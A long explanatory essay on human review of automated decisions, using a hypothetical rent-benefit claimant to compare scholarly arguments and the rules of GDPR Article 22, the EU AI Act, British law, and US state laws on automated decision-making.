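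Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) explains how requiring a human decision can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human may protect the system by absorbing the blame, despite having had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, and the operators who trusted the panel took much of the blame.

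A benefits office can easily put its staff in the same position. If Keller's caseworker has three minutes per claim, cannot see the model's inputs and has to justify every disagreement with the model, her signature gives Keller almost no protection, though it does give the city someone to discipline.

The responsibility gap may be smaller than Matthias feared, at least in public administration. Managers may be unable to predict any one claimant's score, but they choose the label and the threshold and can test how often the system errs. A manager who accepts 500 false flags a year is responsible for them, even if she cannot predict who will get one. Robodebt ran on fixed rules that officials could understand, so the difficulty there was holding them to account.

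Keller still needs someone who must explain the decision in her case to her and can change it. That person could review the case after the software has decided. Even if the software becomes more accurate, someone must still answer for its rare errors. More capable software may even leave reviewers blamed for more errors they had little chance of catching, because as its work becomes longer and more complicated, they can check less of what they sign.

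### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgement on grounds that would hold even if the software were excellent. They expect defences based on catching machine errors to weaken as the technology improves, so they argue from equality instead. In a democracy, those who judge others should be liable to judgement themselves, because citizens then rule themselves rather than merely submit to someone else's power. Software cannot stand trial or go to prison, so on this view it should not judge people who can.

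Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants. They suggest, partly as a joke, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that the possibility of changing places encourages mercy, which they think is impossible to automate, even in principle.

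Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is a means to other ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve differently. For instance, role reversal may be meant to stop judges from making harsh law for other people that they will never face themselves, but a program has no privileges to protect. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it, so the hope for mercy cannot support a right to a human decision.

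Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply succeeds only if good judging is the only purpose of role reversal. A foreign governor might rule wisely and mercifully over people who still do not govern themselves, and the same could be true of a machine. Human institutions often fall short of ideal role reversal too. A wealthy judge, for example, is unlikely ever to claim housing benefit. The argument for role reversal is most persuasive for criminal verdicts, in which a community condemns one of its own members. A parking fine seems unlikely to raise the same concern.

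### The case for leaving decisions to software

Huq thinks that defenders of human review generalise from the wrong cases. A typical example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq argues that if everyone in her position could demand the same review, some undeserving applicants would win as well. Wealth, class and knowledge may also determine who appeals, and a reviewer has no easy way to tell honest claimants from dishonest ones.

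In Keller's city, review could increase the number of mistakes. The system now makes 700 a year, of which 500 are false flags and 200 are missed cases. Suppose reviewers examine all 900 flagged claims and rightly clear 250 of the false flags, but wrongly clear 280 of the 400 claims that do contain an error. There would then be 250 false flags and 480 missed cases, for a total of 730 mistakes. Huq uses the term "undue process" for extra procedure that does more harm than good.

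But whether the review does more harm depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If one false flag does as much damage as two missed cases, the review in this example reduces the damage from 1,200 units to 980. In bail decisions, a missed case might be worse than a false flag, because a defendant whom a reviewer wrongly releases may commit a violent crime. Huq is right that one rescued claimant proves little about a system, and the same is true of a count of errors until someone has decided which errors are worse.

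Coglianese's case is stronger on consistency. He cites a 2011 study of the fifteen most active judges in one office of the US Social Security Administration. Some granted less than 10 per cent of claims and others more than 90 per cent. Unless their cases differed enormously, a claimant's chances depended on which judge heard the claim. Other studies suggest that some Black applicants for disability benefits have fared worse than white applicants. Huq adds that after the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom in sentencing in 2005, differences between judges almost doubled in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

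Designers can adjust a model to reduce a known bias, whereas an agency would have to change the habits of thousands of officials. Automation could also speed up decisions, which matters because the Social Security Administration handles as many as 2.5 million disability claims a year, and people too ill to work suffer from every month of delay. Coglianese goes further and argues that responsible automation fulfils administrative law, which has always tried to stop officials from putting their own interests before the public's. Because a computer's goal must be specified precisely, automation might also push legislators to state more clearly what they want.

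These advantages depend on the software applying a good rule. Robodebt was fast, cheap and consistent, but it applied a bad one. Cen and Raghavan point out that a popular hiring model can reject the same applicant for job after job, while human employers at least make different mistakes. Officials can also be made more consistent without full automation. For example, a program could alert a supervisor when one judge grants far fewer claims than colleagues with similar cases.

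The objection that human review costs too much depends on how many claims people would have to review. If a proper review takes an hour, reviewing all 10,000 claims in Keller's city would occupy about six full-time caseworkers for a year. The 900 flagged claims would take one caseworker about half a year. Although cost is therefore a good reason not to have people review every claim, it is a poor reason to stop someone's rent money before anyone has reviewed the claim.

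Huq's defense of automation excludes decisions that have too little past data, no measurable outcome to predict, or an ethical element. Where machines are suitable, he tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". People could go to court over flawed training data or a system that performs below the standards of its industry. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes from Huq the simpler demand for better decisions, whether by humans or machines, and suggests that the public may in time prefer decisions made by AI.

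Coglianese would replace the right to a human decision with a right to human empathy. American federal employees spend on average less than an hour a week communicating with people outside their agencies, and automation could free them to spend more. The proposal addresses people's wish to be heard, but the official who listens need not have any power over the decision. An official might listen kindly to Keller and still be unable to release the rent money.

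### What each argument requires

The arguments support different kinds of human involvement, and only some of them depend on the limits of current software.

| Argument | Does it weaken as AI improves? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Facts missing from the data | Yes, as software gets better at asking and reading | A person at first instance if the harm is immediate; otherwise a human appeal |
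| Notice and reasons | Partly, if software can report its real grounds | True reasons from any source |
| An impartial hearing | Partly, if software can weigh a reply fairly | A human appeal |
| Accusation from a profile | No | Evidence about the individual, from any source |
| Wish to be heard | Perhaps, if habits change | A human appeal |
| Responsibility | No | An official who can explain and change the outcome, at least on appeal |
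| Open legal standards | Partly | A person at first instance |
| Role reversal | No | A person at first instance, above all in criminal verdicts |

The entry for open legal standards is the most debatable. In 2020 Huq saw no prospect of machines making ethical decisions effectively in the foreseeable future. Language models can now produce a reasonable argument for either side of a hard case, so authority is a better ground for the objection than ability alone. When a legal decision depends on whether a parent has acted "reasonably", reasonable people will disagree about the answer, and the decision partly settles what the community expects of parents. Someone who is subject to the same law and has to defend the decision in public has a better claim to make it than a program, even if the program produces better arguments.

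Whether a person should make the first decision or only hear the appeal often depends on timing. A successful appeal can recover lost money, but not a flat that the landlord has let to someone else. An agency can avoid much of this difficulty by delaying a decision's effect until the time for appeal has passed. If Keller's city kept paying her while an investigator checked her claim, a human appeal would give her nearly everything these arguments support. Because the city stops the payments first, a person should look at her claim before the flag takes effect.

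## Checking whether European or British law requires a human

The location of Rosa Keller's city determines whether a person must look at her claim before the city stops her rent money. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since 2018 prohibited solely automated decisions with serious effects on people, with three exceptions. Britain started from the same text but now allows most such decisions if people can have them reviewed afterwards. The EU's AI Act separately requires the makers and users of risky AI systems to arrange human oversight, but it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Its duties for systems like the one that scored Keller start only in December 2027.

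An organisation can check a decision against Article 22 by asking five questions in order.

1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Is it based solely on automated processing?
3. Does it have a legal or similarly significant effect?
4. Does an exception apply (a contract, an authorising law or explicit consent)?
5. Are the required safeguards in place?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is "no", Article 22 does not cover the decision, but the rest of data protection law still applies. If the answer to the fourth is "no", the organisation must give a person a real part in the decision or stop making it. If the answer to the fifth is "no", even a permitted decision is unlawful until the organisation adds the safeguards.

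The rule is much older than today's predictive systems. France's 1978 data protection law barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on automatic processing that profiled their personality, and it barred agencies and companies from relying on such processing alone. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended similar protection across the Union, but only against processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 22 covers automated processing of personal data in general, "including profiling". A European copy of Robodebt might have escaped the 1995 wording because the scheme averaged incomes and did not evaluate anyone's character, but it would fall within Article 22.

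### Is there a decision?

A letter refusing a loan is plainly a decision, but it is less obvious whether a credit score is one when one organisation calculates it and another acts on it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered this situation in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21).

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete entries she believed were wrong. The agency told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the lenders chose whom to lend to.

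The court disagreed. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. It held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the automated decision. That was the situation here, since the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. Under a narrower reading, the applicant would have had nobody to question. The bank could have said that it did not know how the score was calculated, and the agency, which did know, could have said that the bank had refused the loan.

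An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 by buying its predictions from someone else, or by having a clerk sign whatever the prediction implies. But the court did not say how heavily a decision must rely on a prediction to count as drawing "strongly" on it. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score meets the test, while a bank that approves a third of those applicants after reading their files probably does not. The override rate, the share of the software's outputs that reviewers change, will be useful evidence in such disputes, although a low rate could also mean the outputs were good.

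The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Some lawyers had taken its wording, which gives a person the right "not to be subject to" certain decisions, to mean that the decisions were allowed until somebody objected.

In Keller's city the flag stops her payment, so it is a decision. This would be less certain if a flag only sent her form to an investigator while the payments continued, because the city could then say that the investigator makes the decision. But if investigators confirmed almost every flag, her lawyer could use *SCHUFA* to argue that the score was in effect the decision.

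### Is it based solely on automated processing?

Article 22 does not apply when a human makes a real contribution to the decision, so organisations have a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. The EU's data protection authorities warned in 2018 guidelines that organisations cannot escape the rule by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

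The largest dispute on this point concerns Uber, the ride-hailing company, which the Dutch data protection authority fined €824,990,000 in August 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, attributes the fine to automated decisions under Article 22. The authority found that no human had taken part in the decisions. Uber denies this and has appealed.

If the authority is right, Uber needs one of the three exceptions and must provide the safeguards that go with it. If Uber can show that its staff had a real influence on the outcomes, Article 22 does not apply and the central finding fails. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover for breaches of Article 22, so weak evidence about what a few reviewers did can expose a large company to a fine of hundreds of millions of euros.

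Earlier litigation in Amsterdam suggests what such evidence has to contain. Several drivers had sued after Uber closed their accounts for suspected fraud. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's explanation that a specialist team investigated these cases and that two employees had to agree before closing an account. In April 2023 the court of appeal disagreed, because Uber had not shown what its employees had done in the drivers' cases or what qualified them to do it. The court regarded their part as little more than symbolic.

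The second court asked the right question, because a procedure that requires two employees to agree proves only that the company planned for human review. It doesn't show whether those employees spent an hour on the driver's trip records or ten seconds on a warning message. The GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, so a company that wants to rely on its reviewers should record what they saw, how long they took and what they changed.

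For platform workers, European law now goes further than Article 22. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. Where they have done so, a platform cannot use a contract or the worker's consent to justify an automatic suspension.

### Is the effect legal or similarly significant?

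A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status. Examples in the 2018 guidelines are cancelling a contract, refusing a social benefit that the law provides and denying citizenship.

"Similarly significant" is vaguer. The GDPR's preamble mentions recruitment without any human involvement and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The guidelines add decisions about access to health services and education, and they suggest considering how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes anyone. Most targeted advertising doesn't affect people this significantly, but repeatedly showing high-interest loans to a person in financial trouble may, so the answer depends on the recipient as well as the decision.

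How seriously the suspension affects Keller depends on how long it lasts. If an investigator cleared her flag the same afternoon, the city could argue that nothing significant had happened. But if the check takes three weeks and her rent is due in one, the effect is serious even if she later receives every cent. The city can't defend the suspension by calling it provisional, because she is going without a payment that the law may entitle her to now.

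### Does an exception apply?

The contract exception covers decisions that are necessary to enter into or carry out a contract with the person. The 2018 guidelines interpret "necessary" strictly, so the exception fails if a less intrusive method would also work. Under them, an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may have to sift out the unsuitable ones automatically. A lender with 20 applications a day would find it hard to make the same argument. Keller's city can't use this exception because she claims her benefit under public law and has no contract with the city.

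Public bodies usually need the second exception, a national or EU law that authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. German administrative law lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. The Dutch law that accompanies the GDPR gives general permission for automated decisions needed for a legal duty or a public task, but not for decisions based on profiling. Keller's score of 0.71 is almost certainly profiling, because it uses her personal details to estimate how reliable her claim is. A Dutch city could therefore let software apply a fixed savings limit under the general permission, but it would need a more specific law to stop her payments because of the score.

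The third exception is explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, and a woman who will lose help with her rent if she refuses cannot consent freely. For this reason, according to the GDPR's preamble, public authorities probably cannot normally rely on consent. A lender has a stronger basis for relying on it if applicants have a real choice, such as between an instant answer from software and an answer from a loan officer within a few days, with the same loan terms either way.

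The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or religion. An automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### Are the safeguards in place?

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The intervention can come after the decision takes effect. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain the safeguards, and Article 22 leaves their details to the legislature. People also have a right to an explanation of the logic involved, and the Court of Justice explained what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025.

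Under the guidelines, the person who reviews a contested decision should assess all the relevant data, including anything new the applicant supplies. A help desk that can only repeat the result does not meet this standard.

If Keller's city is in the EU and no special law authorises its system, the system fails at the fourth question. The city could keep the model and have an investigator look at each flagged claim before the payment stops. Or it could keep paying until the investigation ends, so that the flag alone no longer has a serious effect.

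### The proposal to recast Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions "may" be made, but only in the three excepted situations. It also widened the contract exception, which would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Both changes are recorded in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft by the body in which national governments discuss EU laws.

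The change of form could make it harder for people to bring claims, because the article no longer gives them a right, and judges might read a list of permissions more generously than a list of exceptions to a ban. The change otherwise looks modest, since *SCHUFA* already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions.

The second change would have more practical effect. Its supporters can argue that the contract exception would almost never apply under the strict reading, because a person could make nearly any decision if the customer waited long enough. An online shop that lets buyers pay in instalments needs an answer while they are still at the checkout. A loan officer could assess each buyer, but not within seconds. The Commission's stated aim was greater legal certainty for cases like this.

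Opponents reply that companies choose how to design their services. In an interview in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, warned about judging necessity by how a service is designed. Automation could then become lawful simply because a business model depends on it. For example, a lender that dismissed its loan officers could argue that it had to use software because it no longer had any loan officers.

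This objection is strong, but the proposal would not have removed people from the process completely, because customers could still have demanded human intervention under the existing safeguards. It would have moved human involvement from before the decision to after it, and only for organisations that make contracts with people, such as lenders, insurers and employers. A benefits office would still have needed a law authorising its automated decisions.

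National governments were doubtful at first, and the Council's first draft, dated 20 February 2026, removed the change. The news site netzpolitik reported in *Datenschutz-Reform* that fully automated decisions would stay prohibited under the governments' plan. EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), written in April, reports that, after the deletion, an amendment to Article 22 returned at the request of several governments. This version kept the right, the prohibition and the three exceptions as they stand in the GDPR. It moved the more generous reading of "necessary" into recital 38, part of the explanatory preamble. A draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again contains a right not to be subject to these decisions. Under its recital,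 automation can be necessary for a contract even if it is not the only way to reach the decision.

Moving a sentence from an article to a recital weakens it, because recitals only help courts to interpret a law and cannot override its articles. A lender that relied on recital 38 would still have to persuade a judge that its use of software was "necessary". Barczentewicz (2026), who wants looser rules, complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council was cutting the legal text and expanding the recitals, and so giving more power to regulators whose strict interpretations had made reform necessary. Defenders of Article 22 also have reason to dislike the compromise, because the recital would give companies an argument they lack today.

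The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The April and May drafts are weak evidence of what it contains, because provisions moved in and out of the package throughout the year. In April, for example, the Council's negotiators dropped a new article on the use of personal data for AI. *AI* (2026), a protest by the Austrian privacy group noyb, describes how the article was back by October under a different number. The Council's exact wording on Article 22 is in the approved text, document ST 14756/26.

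The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position on the Digital Omnibus. Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the committees on industry and on civil liberties as jointly responsible for it. Their joint draft report of June 2026 largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

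That draft may not pass a vote. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports noyb's assessment that most members of the centre-right European People's Party favour looser digital rules, centre-left members want to keep the present ones, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the Council and the Commission. The existing Article 22 applies until a new one takes effect.

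### Britain: permission first, review afterwards

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026.

The first three questions are much the same as before. When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, the organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The rules apply to "significant" decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement and as a significant effect, so the scope of the rules could change without a new Act.

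The two systems differ on the fourth question. A British organisation no longer needs a contract, an authorising law or consent before it automates a significant decision that uses no sensitive data. It needs only a lawful basis for using the data, and nearly all of the usual ones are acceptable. The old restrictions still apply if a decision relies even partly on sensitive data. The organisation then needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or law that makes the automated decision necessary.

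In return, everyone subject to a significant automated decision gets the same safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

| | EU: Article 22 | Britain: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Permitted, with safeguards |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | Similar restrictions |
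| Person needed before the decision takes effect | Yes, if no exception applies | Usually only if the conditions for sensitive data are not met |
| Human review on request | Required under the contract and consent exceptions; otherwise depends on the authorising law | Required for every significant solely automated decision |

The last row shows one respect in which the British rules are stronger. A British claimant can always ask for a person, whereas a claimant whose benefit is decided under an authorising law in an EU country has whatever safeguards that law contains.

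If Keller's city were in England, it could probably stop her payment based on the score, as long as it told her and gave her access to a reviewer with real power. Stricter rules would apply if the model used information about a disability, which many housing claims mention. The city might then remove disability from the model's inputs, which would make the system easier to justify legally but might make it worse at accounting for a disabled tenant's unusual costs.

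The British approach suits decisions that are easy to reverse and that people notice quickly, such as a declined payment card. It works poorly for Keller because she may fall behind with her rent before anyone answers her request.

The new rules also make official assurances more important, such as the Department for Work and Pensions' promise about its Universal Credit reviews. If the department's staff have real influence, those decisions are not solely automated and the special safeguards do not apply. If they merely confirm the model's choice, claimants are entitled to the safeguards but may never learn this, because the department will have told them that a person decided. Britain therefore needs the ICO's draft test of whether someone can still change the outcome as much as the EU needs its equivalent.

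### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR regulates decisions about people, whatever technology produces them, while the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems. Its strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or evaluate whether people qualify for essential public benefits. A model that scores claims for help with rent would probably count as high-risk.

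The AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A copy of Robodebt would therefore probably fall outside the Act, even though its decisions would fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. An agency that checks only the AI Act could overlook Article 22.

Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The maker must build in suitable measures where this is technically feasible, or tell the organisation using the system which measures to adopt. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

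- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements come close to a definition of meaningful human review, and staff can cite them when a manager allows only three minutes per case. Article 10 covers data quality.

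Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require anyone to review individual cases. The exception is for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most uses of these systems, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. For other high-risk systems, a supervisor who watches many outputs on a screen and can press a stop button may be enough.

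The two laws can therefore give different answers about the same system, so an organisation has to check both. Suppose Keller's city appoints a well-trained supervisor who monitors error rates, understands the model and can suspend it at any time. Her oversight might satisfy Article 14 even if she never sees Keller's claim, but the decision to stop the rent money would still be solely automated under Article 22. Conversely, if a caseworker read every flagged file thoroughly, the decisions might fall outside Article 22, but the system would still break Article 14 if its maker had given her no way to interpret the score.

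Article 14 also has a weakness. It requires that people be "enabled" to notice faults and resist automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A maker could supply a clear manual, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button, and the overseers might still approve nearly everything.

Nobody has to comply with it yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* reports that in March 2026 the Council proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used for credit, recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The Council gave the AI part of the package its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the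 December 2027 date is now law.

The delay gives makers more time to prepare, but many agencies will choose their software before the duties begin. A city that signs a five-year contract in 2026 could find in its second year that the system does not show staff what they need to oversee it. The city can avoid this by writing the requirements of Article 14 into the contract. The delay does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

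## Checking the rules in American states and other countries

Outside Europe, most laws on automated decisions let software act first and offer people a notice or a review afterwards. Two exceptions are California, which from July 2027 will require a person to check dismissals that rely mainly on software, and Canada, which already requires a person to make high-impact federal decisions.

The table compares seven sets of rules by what triggers them, when a person must act, what that person must be able to do and who can enforce them.

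| Rules and starting date | Trigger | When a person must act | What the person must be able to do | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy rules (1 January 2027) | Software replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Afterwards, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Overturn the decision | Privacy agency, attorney general |
| California SB 947 (1 July 2027) | An employer relies "primarily" on software to discipline or dismiss | Before | Corroborate the output with evidence | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors |
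| Colorado SB 26-189 (1 January 2027, enforcement paused) | An output has more than a trivial influence on a consequential decision | Afterwards, on request, if commercially reasonable | Weigh the evidence and override the decision | Attorney general |
| Canada's directive (2019) | Federal software makes or assists an administrative decision | Before, at the two highest impact levels | Make the final decision | Treasury Board |
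| Brazil, Article 20 (2020) | A solely automated decision affects someone's interests | Never; software may do the review | Not specified | Data protection authority, courts |
| China, Article 24 (2021) | A solely automated decision has a major effect | Not specified, but people may refuse the decision | Not specified | Regulators, courts |
| Australia (10 December 2026) | A program makes a significant decision or contributes substantially to it | Never | Not specified | Information Commissioner |

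### What the American Constitution requires

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. Constitutional due process binds governments but not private lenders or employers, and it concerns fair procedure more than who or what makes the decision.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a judge's use of a risk score in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. The program's maker kept the method secret, so Loomis could check the answers COMPAS had used but not how much weight it gave each one.

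The court upheld the sentence because the judge had other reasons for it and said he would have imposed it without the score. It held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must receive written warnings about the program's limits, including that the scores are based on data about groups. The warnings are weak protection, because a judge who knows that a score may be wrong still can't tell whether it is wrong about the defendant in court.

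A federal court in Texas was less tolerant of secrecy in 2017. Houston's school district had used scores based on pupils' test results to decide which teachers to dismiss. A private company calculated the scores, and neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce them. Even known mistakes were hard to correct because rerunning the analysis could change other teachers' scores. The judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores, but rejected their other constitutional claims. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify, so the court never gave a final ruling.

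The difference in outcome makes sense because Loomis could dispute his criminal record and the other grounds for his sentence, whereas a Houston teacher could lose a job over a score that nobody in the district could explain. Both cases make it risky for an agency to rely on a secret score alone, though neither court held that a human must decide.

Rosa Keller might have a stronger argument in an American city if she were already receiving help with her rent. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. A first-time applicant has a weaker claim to a hearing.

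### California's privacy rules

California's new rules on automated decision-making technology apply to businesses covered by its main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), a business is covered if it has annual revenue above roughly US$28 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing data. The rules cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare, but not a city's decisions about benefits.

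They apply only if software replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a person counts as involved in the decision only if that person:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

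If a lender's loan officers meet all three conditions, the lender does not have to offer applicants an opt-out. An officer who looks only at the score fails the second condition, even if she has full authority to reject it.

A business without such reviewers must tell people about the software in advance and let them opt out in favour of another process. It need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified person with the authority to overturn the decision. Some hiring and admissions tools are also exempt from the opt-out requirement if they work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

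The appeal exception will attract businesses because it saves staff time. If a lender's software refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applicants and one in 20 of those 2,000 appeals, staff would have to read 100 files. They would have to read all 10,000 if they took part in every decision. An appeal may be enough for someone refused a credit card, but not for someone refused a flat that goes to another person before the appeal ends.

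The state's privacy agency and attorney general can enforce these rules. Consumers can't sue over violations, so they depend on officials to notice when a company's reviewers are doing nothing.

### Relying "solely" or "primarily" on software to dismiss someone

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, requires human involvement earlier. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, after vetoing a broader bill the year before. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers both public and private employers.

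Under the bill reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on it "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files and interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive written notice that software was the primary basis for the decision and that a human checked it, and can ask for a description of the data.

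National Law Review (2026) points out that the Act does not define "primarily". An employer could therefore argue that the duty to corroborate does not apply because a manager's general impression mattered slightly more than the software's score. But once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the Act requires the employer to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

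A more serious weakness is that the text lets a reviewer corroborate a recommendation with the system's own data, which may contain the original mistake. If software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for slow scanning that was caused by a faulty scanner, a reviewer who checks the scanner's log will find that it matches the recommendation. Robodebt's averages would have passed a similar check against the annual tax records. A careful employer should therefore ask the reviewer to consult at least one independent source, starting with the worker.

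Employees also have little power to enforce the Act. The bill originally let workers sue for damages, but CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed this right during its passage. They also replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation", the closing of a platform worker's account. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover drivers who work as independent contractors, whereas the EU's Platform Work Directive was written largely for them.

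The civil penalty is only US$500 per violation, though courts can add punitive damages and legal fees. According to a critical commentary in National Law Review (2026), employees may be able to seek penalties on the state's behalf under another law, but can't claim lost wages or compensation for distress under this one. Properly checking every dismissal could cost a large employer more than the expected penalties for not doing so.

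### Colorado: review where it is "commercially reasonable"

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026, replaced a 2024 AI Act that never took effect. Its trigger is much broader than California's because it covers outputs that are more than a trivial factor in a decision and affect the result, even when a person decides. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a hiring manager who mainly interviews the candidates that software ranked highest. An employer might fall outside California's rules if the manager studied each file properly, but BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that Colorado has no general exemption for decisions that humans review.

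Colorado's approach is a better way to decide who should be told. A company there must tell people in advance that it uses the software and, if the decision goes against them, describe the software's role within 30 days. Under California's approach, a company that wrongly believes its reviewers are effective will not tell people about the software, so the people best placed to challenge that belief never learn that the software was used.

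People can then ask for human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines this as review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision, considers the available primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also know the system's limits and the main factors behind the output. The definition covers almost everything meaningful human review needs, but it doesn't require that the reviewer have enough time.

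A company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the relevant factors include potential harm, cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff, and a company that refuses review must support its refusal with specific evidence. That should rule out a blanket policy of refusing. But a company could still refuse when complicated software makes review expensive, and these may be the decisions that most need checking.

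This law would probably not help Keller. It lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the state's view that the law does not apply to state and local governments. The law also exempts technology used to prevent fraud.

Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the replacement dropped several duties from the 2024 Act, including annual impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Individuals can still seek corrections in their own cases, but companies no longer have to look for errors that nobody complains about.

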